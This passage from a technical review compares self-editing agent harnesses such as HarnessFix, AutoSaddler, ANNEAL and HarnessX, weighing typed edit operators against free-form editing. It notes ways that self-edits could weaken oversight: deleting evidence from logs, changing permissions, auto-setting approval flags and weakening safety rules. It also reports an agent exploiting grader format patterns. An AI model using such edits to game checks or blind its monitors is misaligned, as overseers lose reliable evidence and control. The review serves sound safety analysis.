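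HarnessFix also has a weakness like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine. It forbids changes to the evaluator but allows edits to the observability layer, and its diagnosis agent relies on logs from the edited harness. An edit that removed evidence from those logs could lower the measured rate of a flaw without making the flaw rarer. HarnessFix reports no such case, and the benchmark would still mark the task as failed.

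HarnessFix can also change permissions. On three of the four benchmarks, the repairs it accepted at least partly involved the governance and security layer. Anyone who wanted that layer to stay unchanged would have to exclude it separately.

### How often the diagnosis matches human judgement

Because the diagnosis selects the operators, the HarnessFix paper compares the system's diagnoses with labels from human annotators. It also varies how much structure the diagnosis agent receives.

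| Evidence available | Responsible step | Location in the harness | Layer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 55.0% | 50.0% | 58.4 | 51.3% |
| Raw log with data-flow links | 70.0% | 65.0% | 73.2 | 66.3% |
| Raw log with data-flow and control-flow links | 77.5% | 72.5% | 79.4 | 73.8% |
| Full representation | 85.0% | 81.3% | 86.2 | 82.5% |

The layer column gives macro-F1, scored out of 100. Each layer's F1 score combines the share of the system's attributions to that layer that were correct with the share of the layer's true cases that the system found. Macro-F1 averages these scores over the layers, so a rare layer counts as much as a common one. The other columns give accuracy.

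The structured log's gain of about 30 points is large enough to matter for any system that lets a diagnosis restrict the edit. Even with the log, HarnessFix chose a different operator from the annotators in 17.5% of cases. Merging similar failures and adding supporting operators should reduce the effect of such errors. The labels record which repair the annotators thought appropriate, so matching them doesn't show that a repair would have worked. A later section examines whether diagnosis directs repair in other systems.

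### Replacing the operators with free-form editing

The main experiments used GPT-5 mini, a small model, on four benchmarks: web research questions (GAIA), software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), app tasks (AppWorld) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified). For each benchmark, the researchers used one existing harness and split the tasks into 40% for finding flaws, 20% for validation and 40% for testing. They then removed parts of HarnessFix one at a time. The figures are success rates on the test tasks, averaged over repeated runs.

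| Version | GAIA (60 tasks) | SWE-bench (100) | AppWorld (90) | Terminal-Bench (34) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 43.3% | 45.3% | 36.7% | 17.6% |
| Prompt repairs only | 50.6% | 48.3% | 37.4% | 18.6% |
| No structured diagnosis | 51.1% | 50.7% | 38.1% | 21.6% |
| Free-form editing | 50.6% | 49.3% | 37.4% | 18.6% |
| No validation tests | 55.6% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 24.5% |
| HarnessFix with nothing removed | 61.7% | 57.3% | 43.0% | 26.5% |

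Across all 284 test tasks, the original harnesses completed about 110, the free-form version about 120 and full HarnessFix about 142. Free-form editing thus achieved less than a third of full HarnessFix's improvement. Taken at face value, these results strongly support using scoped operators to raise task success.

The samples are small, however. The gap between free-form editing and full HarnessFix is about seven tasks on GAIA, eight on SWE-bench, five on AppWorld and three on Terminal-Bench. Repeated runs reduce the noise from the model's randomness, but not from the choice of tasks. All four gaps favour the operators, which would happen by luck one time in sixteen if the operators made no difference, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

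A larger problem is that the ablation removed more than the operators. The free-form version also lacked the repair specification, which limits the files a patch can change and describes the behaviour it must produce. The editor therefore had less guidance as well as more freedom, and the ablation can't show whether the operators, the file limits or the clearer instructions contributed most to the result. Isolating the effect of the operators would require testing a free-form editor with the same file limits and description of required behaviour.

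The free-form version also scored the same as the prompt-only version on three benchmarks and only one point higher on the fourth, even though it could change any part of the harness. It may have mostly rewritten prompts anyway, or its code changes may have done as much harm as good. Evidence from AutoSaddler, below, favours the first explanation.

These results measure task success. AppWorld's tests also check something related to safety, because they fail an agent that causes unintended side effects. But the reported score combines those failures with ordinary ones, so it can't show whether repaired agents caused fewer side effects.

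### Meta-Harness: free-form editing with better information

The free-form editor in this ablation is HarnessFix with a part missing, so it may be a weak example of free-form editing. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) is a tougher comparison because it was designed to work without predefined edit operators and gives the editor more information instead. The editor is a coding agent with access to a folder of the code, scores and full logs of every earlier harness. It decides which failures to study and whether to adjust a few lines or rewrite the whole program. Its instructions state which files to leave alone, and software checks that each new harness has the right interface before it is tested.

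Meta-Harness, which edits without operators, was the strongest automated rival when run from the same starting harnesses, trailing HarnessFix by only 2.6 to 5.0 percentage points. The free-form version in the ablation trailed by 5.6 to 11.1 points and did worse than Meta-Harness on every benchmark. Much of the gap in the ablation therefore seems to reflect a poor free-form editor rather than a weakness of free-form editing itself. HarnessFix had a clearer advantage in efficiency, since Meta-Harness used 63.5% to 100.5% more tokens to produce its repairs.

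The researchers describe HarnessFix's lead over its rivals as statistically significant, with p-values between 0.00024 and 0.00049. A one-sided sign test gives these two values for twelve and eleven wins without a loss, respectively, so the test appears to compare whole benchmark runs. Several runs on the same tasks are not independent, so the p-values understate the uncertainty.

In Lee and colleagues' text classification experiments, the proposed harnesses had a median accuracy of 50.0% when the editor could read full logs and 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. Adding written summaries to the code and scores raised the median only to 34.9%. The editor had the same freedom to edit in all three versions, so the difference of about 15 points came from better evidence alone. This is a reason to doubt that restrictions are the main way to get better repairs.

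On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Meta-Harness produced a harness that completed 76.4% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the best human-designed harness it started from. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for the harness and to test it, so this figure doesn't show how well it would handle new ones. However, they inspected the code for text copied from particular tasks, and their experiments in classification and mathematics used separate test problems.

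The conference abstract of *Meta-Harness* opens with the trustworthiness of AI agents, but it reports results only on task performance and the amount of text the model had to read. An agent that succeeds more often is more reliable in one sense, but it could also be succeeding at something its operator would not have allowed.

#### Six failed edits before a simple addition

The log of the Terminal-Bench search shows a free-form editor learning to limit its own edits. The starting harness completed 64.4% of tasks. The editor's first attempt combined a plausible bug fix with a rewritten prompt and scored 58.9%. Its second kept the new prompt but tried a different fix, and scored 57.8%. The editor then attributed both drops to the prompt, reasoning that its cleanup instructions led the agent to delete files it still needed. With the original prompt restored, the bug fixes alone scored 63.3%,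 and the difference from the starting score could be chance.

Three more changes to the prompt or control flow also lowered the score. On the seventh attempt, the editor chose what it called a "purely additive" change. Before the agent starts work, the new harness collects information about the agent's environment, including the installed programming languages and the files in the working folder, and adds it to the first prompt. Nothing else changed, and this was the best harness found up to that point.

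A vocabulary that allowed one operation per edit would have separated the bug fixes from the prompt rewrite, making the first two tests easier to interpret. This supports the claim that typed edits make a change in behaviour easier to trace. But we can also see from the log that an editor can trace the change without a vocabulary if it has a full history of what it tried. Doing so took several failed versions, which is tolerable on a benchmark but much less so for an agent that handles real payments.

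### AutoSaddler: an ablation of the patch list

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a system developed at Microsoft and several universities, provides a second comparison. It sorts permitted patches into nine types in two groups. Capability patches change executable code, for example by adding a tool or altering the agent's main loop. Steering patches change only text, such as a prompt rule, a tool description or a reminder shown before a particular tool call.

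A schedule gives priority to capability patches during the first pass through the training tasks and to steering patches after that. The diagnosis does not determine which group the editor may use. The editor diagnoses a small batch of failures, writes a patch and tests it on the same batch. If the score rises, AutoSaddler tests the patch on a separate development set. It also records what the patch fixed and broke, and uses this record in later edits.

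Claude Opus 4.6 was both the editor and the agent's model. On GAIA2, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated smartphone, AutoSaddler raised the success rate from 53.0% to 62.0%. When Park and colleagues removed the list of patch types and the schedule, leaving the editor's search without explicit boundaries, the rate fell to 56.9%. As in HarnessFix's ablation, the agent completed more tasks with structured editing, here on a larger test set of 300 tasks.

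Removing two things at once makes it hard to tell how much each contributed, so Park and colleagues ran a finer comparison on 112 of those tasks. The ranges are standard deviations over three test runs.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original harness | 51.5% ± 4.9 |
| Full AutoSaddler | 60.7% ± 2.4 |
| Patch list without the schedule | 54.8% ± 4.4 |
| Neither list nor schedule | 53.3% ± 7.6 |

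Dropping the schedule lowered the score by 5.9 points, and dropping the list as well lowered it by only another 1.5. That second difference is too small to interpret, because chance moved the result by more than 1.5 points when Park and colleagues repeated the whole optimization with the full system, and the new harness scored 58.6%. The list may have helped mainly because the schedule used it to push the editor towards kinds of change it would otherwise have neglected.

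The types of patch support this reading. Without the list and schedule, 91.5% of patches changed only text. New tools, changes to the agent's loop and infrastructure changes made up 4% of patches, compared with more than 25% in the full system. Yet these types most often improved the batch: 83% of new tools did, as did 71% of loop changes and 67% of infrastructure changes. An editor that can change anything may still mostly reword instructions, which would explain why HarnessFix's free-form version did no better than prompt repairs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's edits clustered in the tools folder, so free-form editors can be narrow in different ways.

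AutoSaddler's schedule is an instruction in the editor's prompt, and the editor still made some text edits during the phase meant for executable changes. At the fourth iteration, it attached a reminder to every creation of a calendar event, and at the twelfth it added a rule demanding concise answers. Both affected tasks they were not meant for. At the twentieth, a reminder on a frequently used tool lowered the success rate on the development tasks to 33.8%, from 67.7% seven iterations earlier. AutoSaddler recovered because it kept earlier versions and tested each promising patch on tasks outside the training batch.

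This testing mattered more than the patch list. Without the development set and the recorded lessons, AutoSaddler's success rate on GAIA2 fell to 50.6%, below that of the original harness. In HarnessFix, by contrast, removing the validation tests hurt performance less than removing any other component tested. HarnessFix's scoping may have prevented many of the bad edits that AutoSaddler had to catch afterwards, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

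AutoSaddler also beat Meta-Harness, which scored 53.2% on GAIA2, barely above the starting harness. Park and colleagues gave Meta-Harness at least as many task runs, but it tests every candidate on all 140 training and development tasks, so it produced 20 patches to AutoSaddler's 39. The comparison therefore reflects how each system uses its task runs as well as how it edits. On Terminal-Bench, the two systems found a similar repair. AutoSaddler's final harness lists the installed Python packages before the agent starts work, much like Meta-Harness's description of the environment. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.6 as the editor, which may have made this repair likely with or without a list of patch types.

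Capability patches broke 8% of the tasks that had previously succeeded, and steering patches broke 17%, while both repaired failures at similar rates. These figures measure only task completion, so they don't show that capability patches are safer. A capability patch that adds a tool also extends what the agent can do, and the tool's code can be anything the editor writes. AutoSaddler's structure improved task success partly by encouraging such patches, so its vocabulary made it harder to limit in advance which systems the edits could produce, whereas the safety case for typed edits requires making this easier.

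## ANNEAL and HarnessX: edits that a program can type-check

In HarnessFix and AutoSaddler, a patch's type is only a label on free-form code. ANNEAL and HarnessX let software check more of the edit. ANNEAL's edits are short symbolic statements that cannot contain code, so a parser can check the whole edit. HarnessX accepts code, but the code must fit a slot with declared inputs and outputs, and software checks that it does.

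### Operators with preconditions and effects

In an ANNEAL agent, a planner assembles each plan from operators, which are records of the actions the agent can take. Each operator has a name, parameters, a cost, preconditions that must hold before the agent uses it, and expected effects. In *ANNEAL*'s worked example, the preconditions for booking a hotel are that a room is available on the dates and that the user has a payment card.

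A user asks for a hotel in San Francisco for April 10–12. Both preconditions hold, so the agent calls the booking service, which rejects the request because company policy blocks corporate cards from April 10 to 15. ANNEAL repairs the operator without changing the language model's weights. Trying another card might complete this booking, but the operator would still be wrong, and the next request would be rejected for the same reason.

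The editor, GPT-4o-mini, can propose only three types of edit.

| Edit type | What it changes | Example from the online-shop tests |
|---|---|---|
| Add a precondition | When the planner may use the operator | Check a field before applying a promotional code |
| Refine an effect | What the planner expects afterwards | Recover from a timeout when calculating shipping |
| Update a tool schema | The fields that the agent sends to an outside service | Match a changed interface for placing orders |

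These types differ in how much harm they can do. Adding a precondition makes an operator usable in fewer situations, so any plan possible after the edit was already possible before it. If no plan could reach a forbidden state before, none can afterward, however many preconditions the editor adds. The form of the edit alone therefore meets the second condition of the invariant argument, at least as far as the planner's model of the world is accurate. But a bad precondition can make legitimate tasks impossible.

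The other two types give no such assurance. A refined effect can lead the planner to accept steps it previously ruled out, and a schema update changes what the agent sends. The two accepted patches that the researchers present as verified examples are both schema updates.

### The hotel booking, from failure to patch

ANNEAL takes the failed booking through seven steps.

1. **Localisation.** Software estimates how responsible each operator is for the failure, using changes in the recorded state, similarity to earlier tool logs and the parser's confidence. The hotel-booking operator gets 0.92, the highest of twelve.
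2. **Proposal.** The editor receives the operator, the error, at most ten relevant facts and a few examples of valid patches. It proposes a third precondition, `not_blocked_card(card, dates)`. A deterministic parser rejects any output that doesn't fit one of the three types or the operator's definition.
3. **Scoring.** Software combines four ratings into one score, explained below.
4. **Vetoes.** The value veto blocks a patch that enables a prohibited action or weakens a condition on an obligatory one. The causal veto blocks a patch if its consequences are too uncertain (identifiability below 0.5) or too widespread (impact above 0.6). The hotel patch has values of 0.90 and 0.20, and it breaks no value rule. Either veto overrides the score.
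5. **Human review.** A patch goes to a person if its score is below 0.5 or its risk rating is above 0.6. The hotel patch needs no review.
6. **Trial runs.** The patched operator runs up to eight times in a sandbox and must pass at least 80% of the trials. The hotel patch passes five out of five.
7. **Commit.** ANNEAL installs the patch, tracks how often it works, and can roll it back automatically.

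The score in step 3 is

0.40 × plausibility + 0.25 × consistency + 0.25 × utility − 0.10 × risk − budget penalty

Plausibility compares the probability the language model assigns to the patch with the probability it assigns to a minimal baseline edit. Consistency is 1 if the patched operator has valid types and contradicts neither the current state nor the domain's fixed rules, and 0 otherwise. Utility is the share of similar past failures that the patch would have prevented, with half credit for those it would have made less severe. Risk combines the estimated chance of breaking a value rule, weighted at 0.8, with the share of operators affected, weighted at 0.2. The budget penalty applies only if the checks exceed their budget.

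The hotel patch has a plausibility of 0.97, a consistency of 1, a utility of 0.8 (16 of 20 past failures) and a risk of 0.122, which gives a score of 0.826. The published total of 0.838 leaves out the deduction for risk.

With the patch installed, the corporate card fails the new precondition, so the planner pays with a personal card. The whole cycle takes 1 minute 47 seconds. None of the seven steps addresses whether the user wanted to spend their own money. The guarantee about preconditions doesn't rule out this payment, because the planner could have made it before the edit too.

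### How strict the thresholds are

Some of ANNEAL's thresholds are lenient. It rejects a patch outright only if the score is below 0.18, and a consistent patch gets 0.25 for consistency alone. The human-review rule raises the minimum score for automatic acceptance to 0.5, but plausibility and consistency together can contribute up to 0.65. A patch can therefore qualify with a utility of zero, meaning there is no evidence that it would have prevented any past failure. The trial runs are then the only test of whether it works.

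The rollback rule is more lenient still. With s successes and f failures since installation, a patch's trust score is

(s + 2) / (s + f + 3)

The score starts at 2/3, and ANNEAL rolls the patch back if the score is below 0.3 after ten tasks. At that point, a patch is rolled back only if it has failed at least nine of the ten, because eight failures leave it with a score of 4/13, or about 0.31. Engineers can change these settings, and the researchers recommend stricter thresholds for human review in safety-critical domains.

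### Twenty-seven runs and fourteen patches

The main experiment compares ANNEAL with two agents that never edit their operators. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and keeps nothing from one task to the next. Reflexion also writes notes on its failures for later attempts. Each agent did 25 simulated tasks in each of three settings, with three random seeds, for a total of 27 runs, only nine of them ANNEAL's.

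| Setting | ANNEAL | ReAct | Reflexion | ANNEAL patches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Travel with random disruptions | 100% | 97.3% | 100% | 1.0 |
| E-commerce | 94.7% | 78.7% | 98.7% | 2.7 |

Reflexion succeeded on three more of the 75 e-commerce tasks than ANNEAL did. ANNEAL therefore has no general advantage in task success over the better of the two methods it was compared with, and the researchers' statistical test showed none.

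ANNEAL's advantage is that it avoids repeating errors. In one stress test, the researchers changed the interface of a flight-booking service and reintroduced the same fault in six later tasks. All the agents completed those tasks, but ReAct and Reflexion hit the fault every time and worked around it, while ANNEAL had patched the operator at the first failure and never hit the fault again. In a similar e-commerce test, Reflexion completed 94.4% of the later tasks but hit the original fault on 72.2% of them. An agent that avoids the fault saves time and has fewer chances to improvise a bad workaround, although the experiment doesn't measure whether any workaround was unsafe.

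Comparing ANNEAL with and without its editing procedure gives clearer evidence that the edits help. Without it, the success rate fell from 94.7% to 68.0% in e-commerce and by four percentage points in ordinary travel planning, but didn't change in travel planning with random disruptions. The patches also caused no regressions in a small check, where the agent completed all 30 tasks before and after each set of edits.

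These runs hardly tested ANNEAL's mechanisms for rejecting patches. ANNEAL proposed about fourteen patches in its nine runs, accepted all of them, and never rolled one back. This could mean that the proposals were good and the checks sound, or that the checks were lax. Switching off both vetoes did not change task success. The utility rating also had almost no history to draw on, because the agents started with no stored failures and, in the stress tests, ANNEAL accepted its patch at the first failure.

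The vocabulary was too small to fix some failures. The editor can't create an operator, rearrange a workflow or change a general constraint, and the researchers list fourteen failures involving order constraints that no permitted edit resolved.

### Six escalations of one edit

A separate, more direct test of safety used six order-placement tasks in which the shop's service no longer accepted the agent's old authentication token. On each task, the editor proposed replacing it with a signed session token. The patch broke no value rule, but each time the causal check flagged it as a high-impact change to authentication and referred it to a person. ANNEAL installed nothing and completed none of the tasks. With the safeguards off, it installed the same patch on the first task and completed all six.

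The result shows that the check can hold back an authorisation change even when the change would raise the success rate. But the result comes from one decision repeated six times. The edit also seems to have been the right repair, so the test measures caution rather than the ability to recognise a harmful edit. ANNEAL's decisions on eight constructed patches, including two vetoes, all matched expert labels. Nobody has yet shown how well the vetoes work on harmful patches that an editor proposes in normal use.

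### HarnessX: fixed slots for free code

*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies types to the whole harness. The harness consists of processors, which are pieces of code that run at fixed points in the agent's work. Each point allows only certain changes.

| Point in the run | What a processor may change |
|---|---|
| Start of the task | The system prompt |
| Start of a step | The structure of the message history |
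| Before the model runs | The last user message; it may also add one |
| After the model runs | The response and the requested tool calls |
| Before a tool runs | The tool's input and an approval flag |
| After a tool runs | The tool's result |
| End of a step or task | Nothing |

A processor receives an event and passes on events of the same type. It can leave an event unchanged, alter it, split it into several, block it or stop the run. Because every processor at a given point takes and returns the same type of event, the editor can insert, replace or remove one without breaking the connections between the others. Labels prevent two processors with the same exclusive role from running together. If a processor changes a field it may only read, the software raises an error immediately.

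These substitution rules keep the pieces fitting together through any number of edits, but they don't limit what the pieces do. Chen and colleagues define an edit as an open-ended piece of code or text rather than a choice from a fixed list, and they state that the rules guarantee "type-safety" but not "behavioral safety". An edit could remove a processor that limits spending and still satisfy the rules. It could also add a processor that sets the approval flag on every tool call, since the table allows processors to change that flag.

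HarnessX therefore relies on further checks. A single language model, Claude Opus 4.6 in the main experiments, summarises the logs, plans which kinds of change to try, writes the edits and criticises them. Ordinary software then decides whether to accept each edit. It requires a list of what the edit changes and which tasks it should affect, runs a basic test of any new code, and rejects an edit that breaks a task the agent had solved before.

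Chen and colleagues tested this on GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), WebShop (online shopping) and τ³-Bench (customer service). The table shows success rates before editing and in the best round.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 83.6% → 94.8% | 76.9% → 97.8% | 53.0% → 97.0% |
| WebShop | 60.0% → 76.0% | 55.0% → 73.0% | 36.0% → 49.0% |
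| GAIA | 73.8% → 83.5% | 73.8% → 73.8% | 20.3% → 37.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.4% → 87.3% | 45.5% → 63.6% | 23.6% → 41.8% |
| τ³-Bench | 89.6% → 95.0% | 76.2% → 90.7% | 93.5% → 94.6% |

HarnessX reports an average gain of 14.5 percentage points, but this figure is inflated because the paper uses the same tasks to develop and score the harness and reports the best round rather than the last. It also doesn't compare typed components with unrestricted editing. Replacing the four-role procedure with a single editing session lowered the GAIA score from 87.4% to 86.4%, but both versions used the typed components. The results show that editing this harness can help, but not how much the types contributed.

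### Regressions that passed the check

The rule against breaking solved tasks sounds strict, but a task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing is

1 − (1 − p)²

Suppose an edit lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6 on some task. The chance of passing falls only from 99% to 84%, so the check will usually miss the damage, and the next edit starts from a weaker agent.

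This seems to have happened with GPT-5.4 on GAIA. Its success rate fell from 73.8% in round 4 to 49.5% at the end of the run, a net loss of 25 tasks out of 103, although every accepted edit had passed the check. Chen and colleagues blame small regressions that could not be detected individually. They say the software prevents regressions even when the language models fail, but this result contradicts that claim, and they acknowledge the weakness elsewhere.

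The damage can build up over several edits, as it did in the telecom part of τ³-Bench. Over five rounds, the editor added one reminder after another to the agent's instructions. Compliance with the benchmark's rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. The critic model flagged that all five edits were of the same kind but approved a sixth, and compliance fell to 80.7%. The system recovered two rounds later by replacing the reminders with a structural change.

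Another accepted edit raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's GAIA score from 74.8% to 79.6%. Most of the gain came from a better search tool, but some tasks passed only because the agent exploited patterns in the format that the grader accepted. The rule against regressions can't catch this, because a falsely solved task counts as progress. Log analysis revealed the problem in the next round, and a later edit restricted the tool.

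Types did help with the collapse on GAIA, by making it easier to manage several versions of the harness that differ only in which processors occupy which slots. Chen and colleagues sent each task to the version with the best record on similar tasks, and tested an edit only on the tasks assigned to its version. Success rose to 87.4% and was still at its peak in the last round. The drawbacks for safety are that there are several harnesses to examine and each edit is tested on fewer tasks.

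### Valid patches that lowered success

*Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly counts how often valid edits do harm. Its editor writes each patch as a structured record that names one or more of four points in the agent's run and gives Python code for each. The code can return only certain effects, such as a hint, a blocked action or, in some environments, a forced action. Software validates each patch before installing it.

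In the failure case, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote patches for a small agent, Qwen3.5-9B, doing ALFWorld tasks. Of its 39 valid patches, 21 lowered the success rate on their batch of tasks, 12 raised it and 6 made no difference. Over all 500 tasks, success fell from 41.6% to 35.4%.

The worst patch reduced the successes in one batch from seven out of ten to none. It estimated which stage of a task the agent had reached and forced the action that seemed to come next. On tasks with two objects, it made the agent put the first one down too early, overriding decisions that the agent had been getting right. The patch passed validation because it used a permitted effect at a permitted point. The interface treats forcing an action and giving a hint as equally valid effects, although forcing an action gives a patch much more control over the agent.

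This was the worst result among the six off-the-shelf editors that Shao and colleagues tried on ALFWorld, and the other five improved success slightly. But those scores come from the same tasks whose failures the editors had read. In a harder test, each editor received ten failures per benchmark and wrote one patch for all the remaining tasks. Qwen3.5-397B produced valid patches in eight of nine attempts, but average success fell by 4.3 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced six valid patches, and average success changed by −0.4 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

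Shao and colleagues trained their own 9-billion-parameter editor by rewarding it for the change in success after each patch. In the same test, it produced nine valid patches and raised success by 8.9 points. All the editors had the same interface, so the difference came from the patches they wrote. An acceptance check that reran each batch and discarded the 21 harmful patches would also have left Gemini's agent better off on those tasks. These results all concern task success, not safety.

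### A single field that replaces the model

The types in an edit vocabulary can differ greatly in how much they change. OpenJarvis, a system for running personal assistants on a user's own computer, is an extreme case (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2026, *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*). Each assistant has a typed configuration that covers its language model, the software that runs the model, the agent's prompts and reasoning loop, its tools and memory, and the method for improving it. A cloud model reads the assistant's failures and can propose edits to any part except the improvement method. Permitted edits range from rewording a tool's description to replacing the language model or retraining its weights.

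A separate experiment shows how much the model field matters, even though changing it would look as small in a typed record as changing the retry limit. The experiment replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3.5-9B in two existing assistants and left everything else alone. On PinchBench, a set of everyday agent tasks, success fell from 96.0% to 62.3% in one assistant and from 93.5% to 68.7% in the other. On GAIA it fell from 58.0% to 19.2% and from 55.1% to 22.4%. Adapting the rest of the configuration to the smaller model recovered about 77% of the loss on PinchBench and 57% on GAIA.

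OpenJarvis has an acceptance check that should block a swap this damaging. It groups failures by cause and keeps an edit only if the target group improves and no other group gets worse by more than 1%. With this check in place, widening the vocabulary so that the cloud model could edit all four parts instead of one raised success by 5.5 to 16.5 points across three benchmarks. Choosing edits at random from the same list gave results 7.5 to 21.0 points lower, so the list and the check were not enough by themselves.

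However, the check measures task performance, and a new model may also differ in which requests it refuses, how it handles private information and how easily hostile text misleads it. Even if the new model scored higher on every group of tasks, the owner could learn little about these differences from earlier safety tests of the assistant. Retraining is even harder to assess in advance, because a short typed command can start training that produces weights nobody has examined.

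Another permitted edit adds a cloud model as a tool, which could send a user's data to an outside company and undermine the main reason for running the assistant at home. Saad-Falcon and colleagues disabled this edit in their main local configurations. Disabling it protects the data better than checking task scores would, because adding a more capable cloud model might well raise those scores.

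## Sports Agent, SkillOpt and EnactOpt: typed edits to written instructions

Many self-modifying agents mostly edit text. They rewrite their prompts and their skills, which are written procedures that an agent loads when a task requires them. As with the refund agent's free-text note, nobody can list the possible edits in advance. Software can check which operation an edit performs, which passage it changes and how much it adds, but it can't check how the new text will affect a language model's behavior. A person, another model or a set of test tasks has to do that.

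### Sports Agent: four types of edit, each tied to a cause

Sports Agent is an Alibaba product that answers sports questions using databases, web search and other sources. Engineers maintained an earlier version by hand, and its factual accuracy fell from 88% to 75% in eight weeks as users' questions and the databases changed. In *Sports Agent*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a replacement that diagnoses its own failures and edits its prompt and skills. The diagnosis determines which type of edit the system may make.

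| Type | Diagnosed cause | What the edit does | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The prompt lacks a general rule | Adds, rewrites or narrows a rule for all tasks | No details about particular people or teams, numerical answers or task templates |
| Content | A skill is missing, incomplete or wrong | Creates, extends or corrects a skill | One family of tasks, and no general behaviour |
| Activation | The right skill exists, but the agent did not load it | Changes the skill's description or triggers | Same as for Content |
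| Structure | A skill misleads the agent, or two skills overlap | Merges, splits or retires skills | Merging requires similar text and related failures; retiring requires sustained evidence of harm |

Some diagnoses allow no edit. If the prompt already contains the right rule and the agent ignored it, the system leaves the text alone, because Chen and colleagues think such failures should be handled by model training or by limits in the software. This guards against a buildup of reminders, which eventually lowered compliance on HarnessX's telecom tasks.

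The system groups similar repair proposals, sometimes over many days, and makes an edit only when enough distinct cases support the same change. A Policy edit also needs cases from several types of question, so that a problem with one type doesn't lead to a rule for all of them.

In one example, the original prompt let the agent answer from memory when it believed it knew the answer. When a user asked about James Harden's 2026 visit to China, the agent replied that no public information was available, then asserted that he had not travelled with his team. The agent made similar unsupported claims on other kinds of question, so the system made a Policy edit requiring it to retrieve evidence before answering a factual question and to admit when the evidence didn't settle it. The average score on questions held back from the editor rose from 65.31 to 71.10.

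A separate experiment started with that rule already in place. The agent answered a question about Stephen Curry's career three-point shooting with figures that all came from the database but covered only the regular season, not the playoffs. This time the system edited the skill for career statistics, and the score on related questions rose by 9.29 points. The two cases show why the cause of an error matters, since the general rule about evidence did not specify which seasons to look up.

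Each proposed edit goes through two audits. In the first, a separate language model judges whether the evidence supports the edit and whether it stays within its assigned scope and preserves protected behaviour. In the second, the system runs the old and new versions on the same questions, including some the edit was not meant to affect, and compares the results. The system then combines the edits that pass both audits, tests the combined version on held-back questions, and keeps it only if the score rises by more than the noise in the scoring.

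The test is looser when the system merges or retires skills. The new version may then score slightly lower than the old one, with the same noise threshold as the default limit. Without this allowance, the instructions would almost never shrink. But a round can simplify the instructions without improving anything else, so Wei and colleagues' warning that small tolerances can add up applies here too.

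The limits in the table mostly depend on a model's judgement. Ordinary code could search a Policy edit for players' names, but it could not determine whether a sentence expresses a lasting general principle. The editable prompts and skills also guide the agent's safety policies, and a Policy edit is allowed to narrow an existing rule, so an edit that weakened a safety rule would still have the right type. To stop it, the auditing model would have to detect the problem, or the replayed questions would have to include one where the rule made a difference. Staff still review code and deploy new versions by hand, which adds some protection.

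Across 30 successive versions, Sports Agent's score on a fixed set of questions rose from 78.2 to 89.0, with several declines and a peak of 89.5 at version 19. The score covers qualities such as readability, factual correctness and faithfulness to the evidence, but not safety. Chen and colleagues don't compare the four edit types with free-form editing, so the gain shows that the whole procedure works but not that the edit types are responsible.

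### SkillOpt: exact operations and an edit budget

*SKILLOPT* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft and several universities, has a simpler vocabulary of edits that software can apply directly. It improves a single skill file and leaves the agent's model and the rest of its harness unchanged. The editor may append text at the end of the file, insert text after a given passage, replace a passage or delete one. Except when appending, it must quote the target passage exactly. Software makes each change and records whether it succeeded, so text outside the quoted passages stays intact and a reviewer can trace every change to the edit that made it.

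The editor reads a batch of successes and failures and proposes edits. It merges the proposals, ranks them and keeps at most a set number, called the edit budget. By default the budget starts at four and falls to two. Yang and colleagues compare the budget to the learning rate in model training, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights. An acceptance check keeps the revised skill only if it scores strictly higher on a separate set of tasks. The editor also sees a list of recently rejected edits so it can avoid repeating them.

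The budget limits the number of edits but not their length. A single accepted update on OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about documents, increased the skill from 145 tokens (words or parts of words) to 883. The final skills on the six benchmarks were at most about 2,000 tokens each, short enough to read in minutes, which makes review practical. They stayed short because of how the editor behaved in these runs, and the budget does not guarantee the same in others.

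Yang and colleagues conclude that bounded editing outperforms rewriting without a budget. Their measurements of task success, in per cent, support this only weakly.

| Version | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 4, in the test of components | 87.1 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| Budget of 4, in the test of budget sizes | 86.5 | 78.2 | 56.5 |
| Budget of 16 | 86.8 | 78.2 | 65.3 |
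| No budget | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |
| Budget of 4, no long-term guidance | 86.3 | 55.0 | 59.7 |

In the test of components, removing the budget lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.0 points. But the results include the default budget of four twice, and its two LiveMath scores differ by 4.8 points, more than the supposed benefit of having a budget. The version without a budget beat one of those two scores. In the test of budget sizes, a budget of 16 did at least as well as a budget of four, so the results show no sign that allowing more edits was harmful. SearchQA was the only benchmark where the version without a budget scored below every size tested, and the smallest gap there was 0.9 points.

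The long-term guidance made a much larger difference on spreadsheet tasks. After each pass through the training tasks, SkillOpt compares the agent's results under the old and new skills. It writes lessons for the agent into a part of the file that ordinary edits can't overwrite, and keeps separate notes for the editor on which kinds of edit helped. Removing both the lessons and the notes lowered the SpreadsheetBench score by 22.5 points. As in Meta-Harness, better information about earlier attempts seems to have helped the editor more than a tighter limit on its next edit.

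### A limit on added lines

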